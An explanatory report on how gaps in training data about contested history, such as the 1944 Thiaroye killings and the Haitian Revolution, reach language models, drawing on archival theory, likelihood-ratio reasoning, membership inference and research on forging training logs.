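# Detecting what a language model was never shown about contested history

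## How gaps in the written record reach a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, about the past, including contested history. This report uses that term for past events when states or communities dispute whether they happened, their scale, who was responsible or what they mean. Sometimes the model gives little or no information about such an event. Its training text may have omitted the event, mentioned it rarely or included only one side's account. Its developer may also have trained it or set it up not to answer. An outside auditor trying to determine the reason often has only the model's replies as evidence.

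Thiaroye, a military camp near Dakar in Senegal, is one example. On 1 December 1944, French troops there opened fire on African infantrymen who wanted their back pay after fighting for France and being held captive by Germany. The army recognised 35 deaths, and the authorities jailed 34 other soldiers for armed mutiny. According to Murphy (2015), colonial officials held that the army had defeated a heavily armed mutiny, while the colonised spoke of a massacre of unarmed men. In November 2024, France's president acknowledged a massacre, but the death toll is still unsettled. The official French figure is 70, and several historians estimate 400, according to allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026).

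Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many men died at Thiaroye and who was responsible. Here are four bad replies, invented as examples. The chatbot might say it has no information about any such event. It might falsely report that a fire in an ammunition store killed twelve men. It might give the official account of 1944, that thirty-five men died in the suppression of an armed mutiny, without mentioning that anyone disputes it. Or it might refuse to discuss the topic.

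Each reply suggests a cause but does not establish it. A blank looks like ignorance, but a developer can train a model to claim ignorance of things that appeared many times in its training data. A model trained on only two sentences about the subject would be expected to invent the rest, but a model that its developer has steered away from the true account may also invent one. The official account may come from a corpus in which the army's version outnumbers every other, or from later training on approved answers. Even a refusal proves little about what the model learned, because a filter that reacts to the word "massacre" would return the same sentence if the training data had never mentioned Thiaroye. The cause matters because it determines the remedy. Training a model to speak more freely will not by itself enable it to recount an event that was missing from its training data.

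### Before and during the crawl

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages in which developers collect and clean data, pretrain a model on it, refine the model in post-training, build it into a product, release it and keep updating it. Information about an event can be lost at nearly any of these stages, and some is lost long before anyone builds a model.

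An event reaches a language model only if someone writes it down and the record survives. According to eNCA's *Report calls French massacre of WWII African riflemen premeditated, covered up*, a committee of Senegalese researchers concluded that French authorities altered the infantrymen's departure and arrival records after the 1944 killings at Thiaroye, and that other files have disappeared, contain falsehoods or remain closed. No later stage of training can correct a headcount that someone falsified at the time. The historian Martin Mourre counted at least 1,400 archive sheets about Thiaroye, but they have glaring gaps and contradictions, according to Afrique XXI's *Thiaroye 1944. The Final Shadows of a Colonial Massacre*. Historians call such gaps, deliberate or not, archival silences.

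Paper records also have to be put online before a crawler, the program that fetches pages for a corpus, can collect them, so it cannot fetch an unscanned sheet in a box in Dakar. Censors can delete text that is already online, and writers who fear censorship leave things out. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, treat both as ways in which governments shape training data. Governments can also directly regulate what developers may train on.

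Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit has run since 2008. By its own count, its October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages. Website owners can use a file named robots.txt to tell crawlers to keep out, and OpenAI announced in August 2023 that it would support this convention, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Press Gazette reports that 81% of top American news sites and 77% of top British ones block AI training crawlers. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) lists CNN, NBC and USA Today among 20 publishers that have opted out of Common Crawl itself.

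Paywalls do not reliably keep journalism out of training data. According to PPC Land, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl had been supplying paywalled articles to AI companies, although Common Crawl's website states that it does not go behind paywalls. An auditor therefore cannot treat a paywall as proof that a model was never trained on an article.

When publishers opt out of web crawls, the remaining pages can also skew toward government-controlled outlets, even without censorship. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined state media in English web crawls, counting public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. From late 2024, as publishers opted out, pages from editorially independent outlets fell several-fold, while pages from government-controlled outlets changed far less.

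Language further limits the available text. Much of the web is in English, and in some little-used languages a few outlets provide a sizeable share of all text. In the multilingual corpus that Li and colleagues examined, 17.8% of the Uyghur pages came from the state media of one country or another.

### What filtering leaves

Developers process the raw crawl before training on it. The steps are unusually easy to see for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute published the data along with the models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and then every document in which a language classifier found no English. That left 38.8 billion. The language filter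 would remove a French article on Thiaroye, whatever its merits, as well as testimony in Wolof.

Removing duplicates cut the remainder to 9.7 billion. This step can favour a minority account, because it reduces ten thousand copies of an official communiqué to one or a few while keeping a lone testimony. But if ten thousand articles paraphrase the communiqué, they all remain.

Next the team sorted the remaining documents by quality. A small classifier scored each one by how closely it resembled sample texts the team had judged good, mostly questions with answers and conversations with chatbots. The team could then drop low-scoring documents and repeat the best ones up to seven times. To balance the topics, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would do best on a set of tests. The chosen mixture raised the share of science, mathematics and software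 well above its natural level. The team wasn't targeting history, but this increase left a smaller combined share for all other subjects. The final corpus held 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), of which 76% came from Common Crawl and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) points out that quality filtering implies a value judgement about which text deserves a place in the training data. Many developers have used Wikipedia, books and newswire as examples of good text. An old soldier's transcribed interview does not look much like any of these, so a filter based on them may remove it.

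Safety filters remove text that the developer considers harmful, and the crudest are lists of words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) explains that one list of sexual vocabulary, which Google's C4 corpus made well known, removes text containing a listed term regardless of context. Such a list could remove a survivor's account of wartime rape along with pornography.

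### Pretraining, post-training and the finished product

Pretraining on this text, the pretraining corpus, adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve its prediction of each next token. The model does not store events as separate entries. An event that appears in thousands of passages will usually leave a strong trace in the weights, while one that appears in a single passage may leave almost none.

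Surprisal measures how improbable a model finds a text. For one token it is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, in bits, and for a passage one adds up the figures for its tokens. Take the words "the soldiers at Thiaroye were" and the continuation "unarmed", with invented probabilities and the simplifying assumption that "unarmed" is one token:

- A model that gives "unarmed" a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits.
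- A model that gives it a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits.

The higher figure means that the model gave the word a lower probability, but it does not show why. Its training data may have contained little about Thiaroye, or mainly the mutiny version, or the sentence may just be worded unusually.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues a text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on sample answers, then reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. For Olmo 3, it used 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. Developers can still use it to teach a model to decline to discuss a subject,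 change the subject or recite an approved version. The knowledge may remain in the weights after such training, or the training may have damaged it, but the user sees the same answer either way.

Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, often with standing instructions and filters that check inputs and outputs. These filters can themselves be language models. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, one of those that Stranisci and colleagues examined, flags politically sensitive topics, among other categories. Filters can hide what a model learned in training. Many products also search the web, which can make a model appear to have learned more than it did, because a chatbot can repeat a news report on Thiaroye that it has just retrieved and that wasn't in its training data. An auditor who wants to test the training has to switch the search off.

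### Four causes of silence

All these routes lead to four conditions that an auditor would want to tell apart. The examples below use an invented event, the 1952 police shooting of striking dockworkers in the fictional port of Velmar.

An event is absent when the pretraining corpus contains nothing about it. In this version of the invented case, the police burn their files, the only newspaper closes, and the families' recollections are stored on cassettes in a parish hall.

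An event is scarce when the corpus mentions it too rarely for the model to learn it reliably. Three pages on Velmar get through the filters: a thesis with one footnote on the strike, a docker's obituary, and a forum post that gives the wrong year. There is no exact threshold for scarcity, since a larger model may learn from a handful of passages what a smaller one misses.

Coverage is one-sided when the corpus mentions the event but contains mainly one party's account. There are now four thousand pages about Velmar, nearly all based on a police statement that the dockers fired first. The findings of the union's own inquiry exist online only as a photograph of a typescript.

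Knowledge is withheld when the model learned it in training but does not state it when asked. Here the corpus has ample coverage of Velmar from both sides, but the developer needs a licence to operate in the country, so it trains the model to answer that it cannot discuss the strike.

Omission means that an event or a viewpoint is absent, or nearly absent, from the pretraining corpus. A one-sided corpus therefore omits a viewpoint even if it covers the event at length. A refusal is an explicit non-answer, either from the model or from a filter around it. Withheld knowledge often shows up as refusal, but either can occur without the other. A model that learned both the police statement and the union's version but repeats only the police statement withholds knowledge without refusing. A filter can also block a question that the model could not have answered, in which case there is a refusal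 but no withheld knowledge.

The causes also combine, which makes a single diagnosis difficult. If a government both censors the web and regulates chatbots, a model may be trained on one-sided text about an event and also instructed to refuse questions about it. Without the refusal, the model would give the official account.

### What an auditor can see

How much of this an auditor can work out depends on access, which comes at roughly three levels. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the model's replies and, from some developers, token probabilities, from which the auditor can compute surprisal. An audit with only this access is a behaviour-only audit. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call access to outputs "black-box" and access to some internal information, such as probabilities, "grey-box". They note that an auditor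 with black-box access cannot study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. This is a serious handicap when auditing contested history, because a refusal may come from a filter.

An auditor with the weights can run the model without the company's filters, examine its internal activity and retrain it. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer offers for download. But access to the weights typically doesn't include the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes.

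An auditor who has the training data can search it for Thiaroye, count the passages and read whose account they give. This is the most direct evidence of whether coverage of an event is absent, scarce or one-sided. It does not show what the model learned from those passages, and an auditor who has only the pretraining corpus cannot check the post-training data. Olmo 3's makers released both, but they are an exception. Transparency about training data is limited and inconsistent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

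The central question is whether an outside auditor can distinguish the four causes using only the model's behaviour. Omission and refusal can be compared on two measures. Detectability is how reliably an auditor with a given level of access can establish that something is missing from the answers and identify the cause. Correctability is how far, and with how much effort and expense, someone can then get an accurate and fuller account from the model, whether by rewording the question, supplying documents, retraining the model or removing a filter. A fault can rate high on one measure and low on the other. An auditor may spot a fault in the first reply that only the developer can remove, or spend months finding a gap that a user can fill, at least for one conversation, by pasting in the right document.

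## How historians and archivists show that a record is silent

Historians have long had to explain why an event is missing from the written record. In *Silencing the Past*, the account archivists cite most often, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) argued that silences enter history at four moments: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when they decide in retrospect what mattered.

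Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci's disappearance from history shows how this works. He was an enslaved man, probably from the Congo, who commanded a rebel camp in 1791, early in the uprising in the French colony of Saint-Domingue that ended with Haiti's independence in 1804. He rose to colonel. In 1802, while Henry Christophe and other leading black officers were fighting on the French side, Sans Souci kept up a guerrilla war against them, and the French lost 400 men in one day's fighting that September. Christophe later turned against the French again, asked Sans Souci to a meeting, and had his soldiers kill him there.

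No portrait of Colonel Sans Souci is known, but Christophe commissioned one of himself. The papers that the French commander Rochambeau kept contain more than fifty entries on the minor French general Fressinet, eleven on Christophe and one on Sans Souci. Sans Souci's rank and early role in the uprising had been in print since the late eighteenth century, but most historians mentioned him only in passing, often without a rank or first name. Christophe, by then king of northern Haiti, built a palace near where the colonel was killed and named it Sans Souci. Several later writers traced the name to Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam, which left the colonel out of the story.

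Trouillot separated the moments because they call for different remedies. If nobody ever drew the colonel, archival research can't recover his face, but anyone could have looked up his rank. The moments overlap in practice, and Trouillot offered them as tools for thinking. A reader who noticed only that the colonel was missing from a textbook could not have told at which moment he had been left out. To find out, Trouillot had to compare the earlier records.

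### The Haitian Revolution, erased and trivialised

In *An Unthinkable History*, a chapter of the same book, Trouillot turns to the larger case of the revolution itself. He starts with a colonist who assured his wife in 1790 that a revolt was impossible. When news of the uprising reached France the next year, Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founder of the Society of the Friends of the Blacks, told the French assembly that the news had to be false. He argued that fifty thousand slaves could not act together so quickly or conceive of rebellion on their own, and that French troops would have beaten them anyway. Once the facts were beyond doubt, people in France and the colony looked for royalist, British or republican conspirators behind the uprising. Trouillot claims that the revolution was "unthinkable" for Europeans of the time, who had no category for enslaved people making a revolution. Many of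 the written sources therefore described it from the start as something smaller than a revolution.

Later historians, in Trouillot's view, repeated this in two ways. Some erased the event, mostly in textbooks and general histories. A Penguin dictionary of modern history covering 1789 to 1945 had no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue, and the revolution scarcely appears in Eric Hobsbawm's well-known book on the age of revolution. Specialists could not deny that the revolution had happened, so they tended to trivialise it, which Trouillot calls banalization. They explained each escape from slavery separately, one by hunger and another by a cruel master, which hid the general resistance. They also credited the uprising to outside agitators and passed over evidence that the rebels had their own programme, which included three days a week to work their gardens and an end to the whip.

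French governments and colonists left many records of the Haitian Revolution, and Trouillot concluded that "effective silencing does not require a conspiracy". He showed the silence by comparing how often historians mentioned the revolution with how large an event it was. Saint-Domingue was France's most valuable colony, and France lost nineteen generals there and more men than at Waterloo. Yet the huge histories of revolutionary France that appeared around the bicentenary in 1989 barely mentioned the revolution there.

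The weakness of this method is that casualty figures don't settle how many pages an event deserves. This matters little when a dictionary has no entry for the event, but more when a critic says historians gave it the wrong emphasis, because the critic must then justify what the right emphasis would be.

An auditor of chatbots would face the same difficulty. A simple question can expose a model that can't describe the Haitian Revolution, but testing only whether a model knows the uprising happened would miss one that gives the correct dates and names but attributes the uprising to royalist agents. Trivialisation may also be harder to correct. Trouillot doubted that one great book, or even many more studies of slave resistance, would fully undo the silence, because the problem lay partly in how historians interpreted the facts. By the same reasoning, adding documents to a corpus might teach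 a model more about the revolution without much changing the slant of its answers.

### Finding what is missing

Trouillot could measure the silence because he knew from other evidence what to look for. Most practical methods are ways to obtain such evidence. Suppose the police archive contains nothing about the invented Velmar shooting discussed earlier.

A historian might look for gaps in a record by comparing it with an independent archive. If a hospital's admissions book lists eleven gunshot wounds on a day for which the police log is blank, the log has a gap. The comparison works only if the second record is independent, because a newspaper that copied its stories from the police would have the same gaps.

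References to missing files are another clue. A letter in the police archive may cite an inspector's report of 14 May that is no longer in its box. The letter shows that the report existed and roughly what it was about, but not what it found. Historians can learn less from a gap in a numbered series. If incident reports 211 and 215 survive and the three between them do not, someone may have destroyed them, but a clerk may also have misfiled them or spoiled the forms. Moss and Thomas, in *Archival Silences*, question whether "silence" is too mild a word for a category that includes deliberate destruction and concealment. But a neutral word may be accurate when a historian has only the numbering to go on.

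Even a hostile archive can contain traces of the people its makers wanted to suppress. In *Of Things Said and Unsaid*, Carter describes how researchers read such records "against the grain", looking for what officials left out and what they wrote down without meaning to help anyone. The files of prisons, mental institutions, residential schools and concentration camps are often the only surviving records of the people held there. The anthropologist Ann Laura Stoler, who studied the Dutch East Indies, urged historians to read colonial archives along the grain as well, because the officials' categories and worries show what they thought worth recording.

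All these methods need a starting point. Carter asks who would notice the absence of a group that had disappeared from both the archives and living memory, and finds no easy answer. Audits of language models have the same limit, since an auditor can't write a question about an event that nobody remembers. An auditor can ask about Thiaroye because people kept the memory of it alive.

### When silence is evidence

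In the cases so far, the historian knew from other sources that something happened. An argument from silence instead concludes that an event did not happen because a source fails to mention it. The historian Gilbert Garraghan set two conditions for this argument: the writer would certainly have known of the event if it had happened, and would certainly have recorded it if they had known. Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence* (2024) reproduces the passage in which he sets them out.

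Trouillot applies the argument from silence to the supposed link between Christophe's palace and Potsdam. Karl Ritter, a German-speaking geographer, visited the palace eight days after Christophe's death, sketched it, and remarked several times on its European features, but never mentioned Potsdam. Trouillot calls this the strongest evidence against a strong connection, but he offers two explanations for it. Ritter may never have heard of a link, even from the other Germans in Haiti, which would be evidence against one. Or he may have heard of it and thought it unimportant, in which case his silence would not help settle whether the link existed.

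Showing that a writer would have recorded a fact is usually harder than showing that the writer knew it. Caribbean planters knew when enslaved women gave birth, and had a financial interest in knowing. But they left many births out of their registers, because so many infants died that it was more practical to wait to see whether a child survived. The French general Pamphile de Lacroix knew both Christophe and Colonel Sans Souci, and recorded a conversation with Christophe about the colonel. Sixty pages later he named the palace of Sans Souci without mentioning that the colonel shared its name. Trouillot thinks a coincidence very unlikely, so a historian who concluded from Lacroix's silence that the two names were unconnected would probably be wrong.

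Philosophers have been wary of the argument from silence for these reasons. According to *Revisiting the Argument from Silence*, John Lange held that it can suggest a conclusion but never prove it, and that historians have to judge each case separately. Historians can also compare how likely the silence would be if the event had happened with how likely it would be if it had not.

An auditor of a language model, by contrast, usually knows that the event took place and wants to infer from the model's silence that the training text lacked it. Garraghan's conditions carry over with small changes. If the corpus had covered the event, the model would have learned about it, and if the model had learned about it, it would say so when asked. The first condition fails when coverage is scarce, and the second can fail because of post-training. Garraghan attributed a writer's silence to ignorance, deliberate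 omission or lapse of memory, which correspond fairly closely to absent, withheld and scarce. His list doesn't include one-sided coverage, perhaps because a writer who repeats the official version isn't silent in the ordinary sense. The Society of American Archivists' definition of archival silence does allow for it, because it includes the distortion of documentation as well as its absence.

### Training data as an archive

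If a corpus works like an archive, archivists may know how to make its gaps visible. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, call pretraining datasets informal archives. Archivists judge which records are worth keeping, which they call appraisal. People who build a corpus do the same, mostly with automatic filters. In both cases, a small group decides what later users can find.

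A corpus can also spread beyond its first purpose. University researchers assembled BookCorpus for a project on the similarity of sentences. Google then used it to train BERT, an early language model, and other developers used it too. Critics later found problematic content and probable copyright breaches in it, and its makers stopped distributing it, but copies still circulate. An auditor who compares two models should remember that if both learned from the same corpus, they may share its gaps, just as the newspaper that copied the police repeated their omissions.

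Archives and corpora differ most in how well they document their sources. Archivists record where each item came from, but most pretraining datasets have little or no such information. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus used to train its GPT-2 model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. It published a list of the most common sites but never the corpus.

Desai and colleagues recommend that developers document which data they used, how and why they chose them, and what they left out, even when they can't release the text itself. They also want developers to provide guides to what the data contain, like an archive's finding aids. One example is a search tool for ROOTS, a corpus in 59 languages, which lets users look for a passage. They suggest that affected communities help set the criteria for removing text as toxic or low in quality, but warn that this can burden people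 who are already marginalised. Archivists who hold hateful colonial records have sometimes consulted such communities and added notes to the records.

The paper does not test whether these proposals would have exposed any particular gap. Documentation would help with losses that occur while developers assemble the corpus, but not with records falsified or destroyed earlier.

The comparison with an archive fits the training corpus much better than the trained model. When a folder goes missing from an archive, the catalogue may still list it, and the shelf may have a gap. A paper file can preserve a change of ink or a crossed-out line. A model's weights have no shelf marks or numbering. If a document was missing from the training data, the model can still write a fluent paragraph, so the user may see no sign of the gap.

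Finn and Khosrowi, in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, similarly worry that when chatbots search digitised archives, such as those of the European Parliament, their answers may look like a complete view. In their example, an answer draws on at most ten documents, out of 75,000 files that have passed a quality check, in a collection of 1.5 million. One admirer on social media praised the history provided by the Parliament's chatbot as "not intermediated". Such comments are weak evidence of how people in general use these tools, but the worry applies more strongly to a model answering from its training alone, because the archive chatbots at least cite the documents they used.

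Comparison with an independent record is the historian's method that transfers best to language models, provided the auditor can find such a record. References to missing files have only a weak counterpart. A model trained on passing mentions of Velmar might connect the name with dockers and a shooting and be unable to add anything, but it might also have guessed that connection from the wording of the question. Gaps in a numbered series have no counterpart in a model.

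### Silences that cannot or should not be filled

Some gaps in the historical record cannot be filled. *Venus in Two Acts* (Hartman, 2008) is about Venus, a name that recurs in the archive of Atlantic slavery, and the impossibility of learning anything new about her. One woman of that name died aboard a slave ship. History News Network describes Hartman's attempt to recover her from the slave trade's records, which Hartman calls "a death sentence, a tomb". More of these records would mostly add to what her captors wrote. A language model could easily give her a childhood and a voice, but both would be fiction. The most accurate answer is that the records do not contain these things, with an explanation of why.

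Carter distinguishes "unnatural" silences, which the powerful impose, from "natural" ones, which people choose. A community may keep its records out of a state archive because it distrusts the state, or because it wants its stories passed on by retelling, even if they may one day be lost. Some groups have built their own archives, such as the Canadian Lesbian and Gay Archives. Carter thinks archivists should fight imposed silences, including those that officials create to hide wrongdoing, and respect chosen ones, but he admits that the two may be hard to tell apart. Well-meant attempts to fill a silence can also do harm, since an outsider who records a group's oral history may change its meaning when transcribing it.

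Adding missing material to a language model's training data is not always a correction. The model's answers may have the same gap whether an army has locked away records or a community has kept its stories to itself, so an auditor would have to ask the community which is the case.

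## What outputs can prove about missing training data

A historian who suspects a gap in the Velmar police log can check the hospital's admissions book. An auditor who has only a chatbot's replies has no second record of the training data, and must reason backwards from the replies. In the forward direction, a developer takes a corpus D and a training procedure T, makes some random choices r, such as the order of the documents, and gets the model's weights W:

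W = T(D, r)

Training with the same corpus, procedure and random choices produces the same weights, apart from small hardware errors. The weights then produce the replies, which are sometimes filtered before the auditor sees them. The auditor cannot work out from the replies exactly which corpus was used, because many different corpora could have led to the same replies.

Suppose a toy model only counts which word follows the phrase "the dockers were". In one corpus, one page continues with "unarmed" and three with "armed". In another, a thousand pages continue with "unarmed" and three thousand with "armed". The model gives "unarmed" a probability of 1/4, or a surprisal of 2 bits, in both cases, so even an auditor who can see its exact probabilities can't tell whether coverage was scarce or ample. In a real language model the number of mentions does matter, but training compresses trillions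 of tokens into billions of weights and loses most of the detail about which text the model learned each thing from.

### Knowledge without the main documents

A model may be able to describe the Velmar shooting even if its corpus lacked the police statement, the union's inquiry and every newspaper report. A docker's obituary might mention the deaths of 1952, and a travel guide might describe the memorial. The developer might also have trained the model on text written by another model, whose corpus included the inquiry. If the model gives the right death toll, the auditor learns that the figure was probably somewhere in the training data, but not which text it came from.

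Researchers have the same trouble with membership inference, which tests statistically whether a particular text was in the training data. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) reports that these tests often fail when only an exact copy counts as a member, so other researchers have suggested counting texts with nearly the same meaning. The paper shows that the tests remain unreliable under this looser definition, because someone can plant text in the training data that makes a test give the wrong result. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership "an inherently fuzzy concept".

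A model can also lose what it learned from a document. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a GPT-2 model and found that it predicted passages from its training data better than passages it had never been trained on. This advantage was largest just after the model trained on a passage, then gradually shrank. If the only page about Velmar came early in training, the finished model may be unable to answer questions about Velmar.

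### Silence as a likelihood ratio

Statisticians would write the comparison behind an argument from silence as a likelihood ratio. For an auditor who gets a particular reply, it is

LR = P(reply | event absent) / P(reply | event withheld)

where P(reply | event absent) means the probability of that reply if the corpus contained nothing about the event. A ratio of 1 means that the reply does not help to choose between the explanations. To reach a conclusion, the auditor also needs prior odds, meaning how plausible each explanation looked before the test. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

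Suppose an auditor asks a model in which year the police shot striking dockers at Velmar. Any year other than 1952 counts as a wrong answer. If the model gives the right year, admits ignorance or refuses to answer, the reply counts as "other". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| State of the training data | Wrong answer | Any other reply |
|---|---|---|
| Event absent | 80% | 20% |
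| Event scarce | 50% | 50% |
| Event well covered but knowledge withheld | 20% | 80% |

Output-based tests for missing training data assume that a model with no information about an event tends to guess, one trained on a few pages about it sometimes gets the year right, and one trained to decline usually declines.

The chatbot wrongly answers 1961. This answer is four times as likely if the event was absent as if the knowledge was withheld (80/20), but only 1.6 times as likely as if the event was scarce (80/50). An auditor who began by considering the three explanations equally likely should now assign about 53% to absent, 33% to scarce and 13% to withheld. Another auditor may have begun 90% sure that the knowledge was withheld, because the local regulator orders chatbots to avoid the subject, and split the rest equally between the other two. After the same answer, that auditor should still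 put withholding at about 73%. Both calculations are correct, but the auditors still disagree because one wrong answer is too weak to outweigh their different starting assumptions.

The table leaves out one-sided coverage because the police and the union agree about the year. To test for it, an auditor would have to ask who fired first. Even then, a reply that gave only the police version could result from either a one-sided corpus or later training.

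The invented percentages are hard to replace with real ones. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), a membership test for single records, faces a similar problem. It compares the audited model with "shadow" models that researchers train to imitate it, so that they can allow for some texts being harder to predict than others. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) calls LiRA the gold standard for high-precision inference but notes that it needs hundreds of shadow models per sample, which an outsider auditing a large chatbot could not train. An easier option is to ask the chatbot about invented events, such as the Velmar shooting, and measure how often it makes up a date. This would give a rough figure for the first row of the table, but the other two rows have no such easy control.

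### Asking again

Asking more questions can make the evidence much stronger. Suppose the auditor asks ten differently worded questions, each with the probabilities in the table, and the chatbot gets eight wrong. If the answers are independent, each wrong answer multiplies the odds of absent against withheld by 4, and each of the other two replies divides them by 4. The combined ratio is 4⁸ / 4² = 4,096, which nearly rules out this kind of withholding. For absent against scarce, the ratio is only 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9. Starting from equal odds, there would still be a 13% chance that the corpus contained a few pages on Velmar.

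If the developer had instead trained the model to give a false year rather than decline, so that it answered wrongly 80% of the time, the third row of the table would match the first. Every reply would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and so would ten thousand replies together. The auditor would need a different kind of question or access to the model's internals.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Asking the same model the same question a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how often it gets that question wrong, say 72%. But the 80% in the table is an average over many absent events. Some absent events might produce errors 60% of the time and others 95%, while the range for scarce events might run from 25% to 80%. A rate of 72% fits both, however precisely the auditor measures it. Questions about different details, such as the street or the name of the ship in port, add more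 evidence than repeats do, though a model that is wrong about one detail is likely to be wrong about others.

More samples help when the auditor has a text to compare them with. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs only a model's text output. The researchers give the model the start of a passage, collect many continuations, and check how much their wording overlaps with the rest of the real passage. The test tended to work better with more continuations, but it worked less well on newer models such as GPT-4o.

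If the chatbot claims ignorance of the event ninety-nine times but correctly names the street, the inspector and the ship on the hundredth, it almost certainly had information about the event, provided that web search was off and the question didn't reveal those details. No reply can show as firmly that the information was missing. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) makes a similar point about documents, that failing to detect one in the training data is not evidence that it was missing, and proposes a separate test for non-membership.

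### Testing a thousand events

An auditor looking for unknown gaps would want to test many events, but most of the resulting flags can be wrong even when the test seems quite good on a single event. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 events are absent from a corpus, and the test correctly flags 80% of the absent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 16 real gaps and 49 false ones, so about three-quarters of the flags are wrong.

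The auditor could use a stricter threshold. Holding the false alarm rate for each event to 5% divided by 1,000, or 0.005%, would keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole audit below 5%. A test that strict would probably miss many of the 20 real gaps. Retesting the 65 flagged events with new questions may be better. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, about 13 real gaps and two or three false ones would remain. The errors might not be independent, because a town whose name has three spellings could cause errors in both rounds. The auditor should publish how many events were in the original list, because a report that showed only the three worst failures would make chance errors look like a pattern.

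### Can a developer forge a training history?

Even a model's weights do not uniquely identify its training data. This became an issue in research on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model, for example when someone invokes the European right to be forgotten. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a company cannot use the weights to prove that its model no longer depends on that person's data, because training on a different dataset can produce the same weights.

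Their argument depends on how training works. At each step, the program takes a small batch of b examples, calculates how each one would change the weights to reduce the model's error, and applies the average:

new weights = old weights − η × (1/b) × (sum of the b gradients)

Here η sets the size of the step, and a gradient is the list of changes that one example contributes, with the signs reversed. Only the average across the examples in the batch affects the weights. Two examples that would move a weight by +0.5 and −0.1 give an average of +0.2, and so do two that would move it by +0.3 and +0.1. A developer who wants to hide a document can therefore look for a replacement batch without it that produces almost the same step. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The developer keeps every saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint) and changes only the log of which data led from one to the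 next.

Thudi and colleagues illustrate the problem of proving unlearning with a Lego castle built from bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder paints it to look like another friend's and claims never to have used it. Photos of the construction don't help, because the builder can alter them. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can show only that it followed a particular unlearning procedure, which must be open to outside scrutiny.

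A developer might use forging to deny having trained on a government's propaganda. It could also try the reverse by adding the union's inquiry to the log of a model that never trained on it.

Later researchers doubted that forging works this well. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Teodora Baluta and co-authors gave conditions that a verifier can check at a given checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other batch produces exactly the same step. They held at every checkpoint the team sampled, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. The team attributed the discrepancy to looser definitions in earlier work, which had accepted small mismatches. These grow during training and lead to noticeably different final models. In a talk of the same name, Baluta (2023) presented the result as a way for courts to settle claims that companies had trained on copyrighted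 work.

However, even an honest developer would find it hard to produce an exact match. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give slightly different totals, and graphics processors often change the order. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these harmless errors by repeating training steps on four small neural networks, then tested the known forging methods on the same networks. When every example in a batch was replaced, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest harmless error in the two more precise number formats and about 100 times in the least precise. A verifier who knew the normal level of error would easily detect such a forgery.

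Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was harder to catch. At the lowest precision, the mismatch was sometimes no bigger than the harmless errors. But the forger would have to succeed every time the example appeared in training, and the method's performance varied widely from step to step. Suliman and colleagues also warn that the tolerance is hard to set. In one of their examples, a verifier who chose it by testing a single graphics card would reject a genuine log from a different card. Their largest network had 5.7 million parameters, so the results may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

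*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives an upper bound on the share of all possible data points that would serve as a forgery within a tolerance ε. Under certain assumptions, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A forger is therefore very unlikely to find a suitable point by chance and would have to construct one, and a constructed point might look odd enough for a statistical test to detect. The theorems treat data as points in a continuous space, so they do not apply directly to text, which consists of separate tokens.

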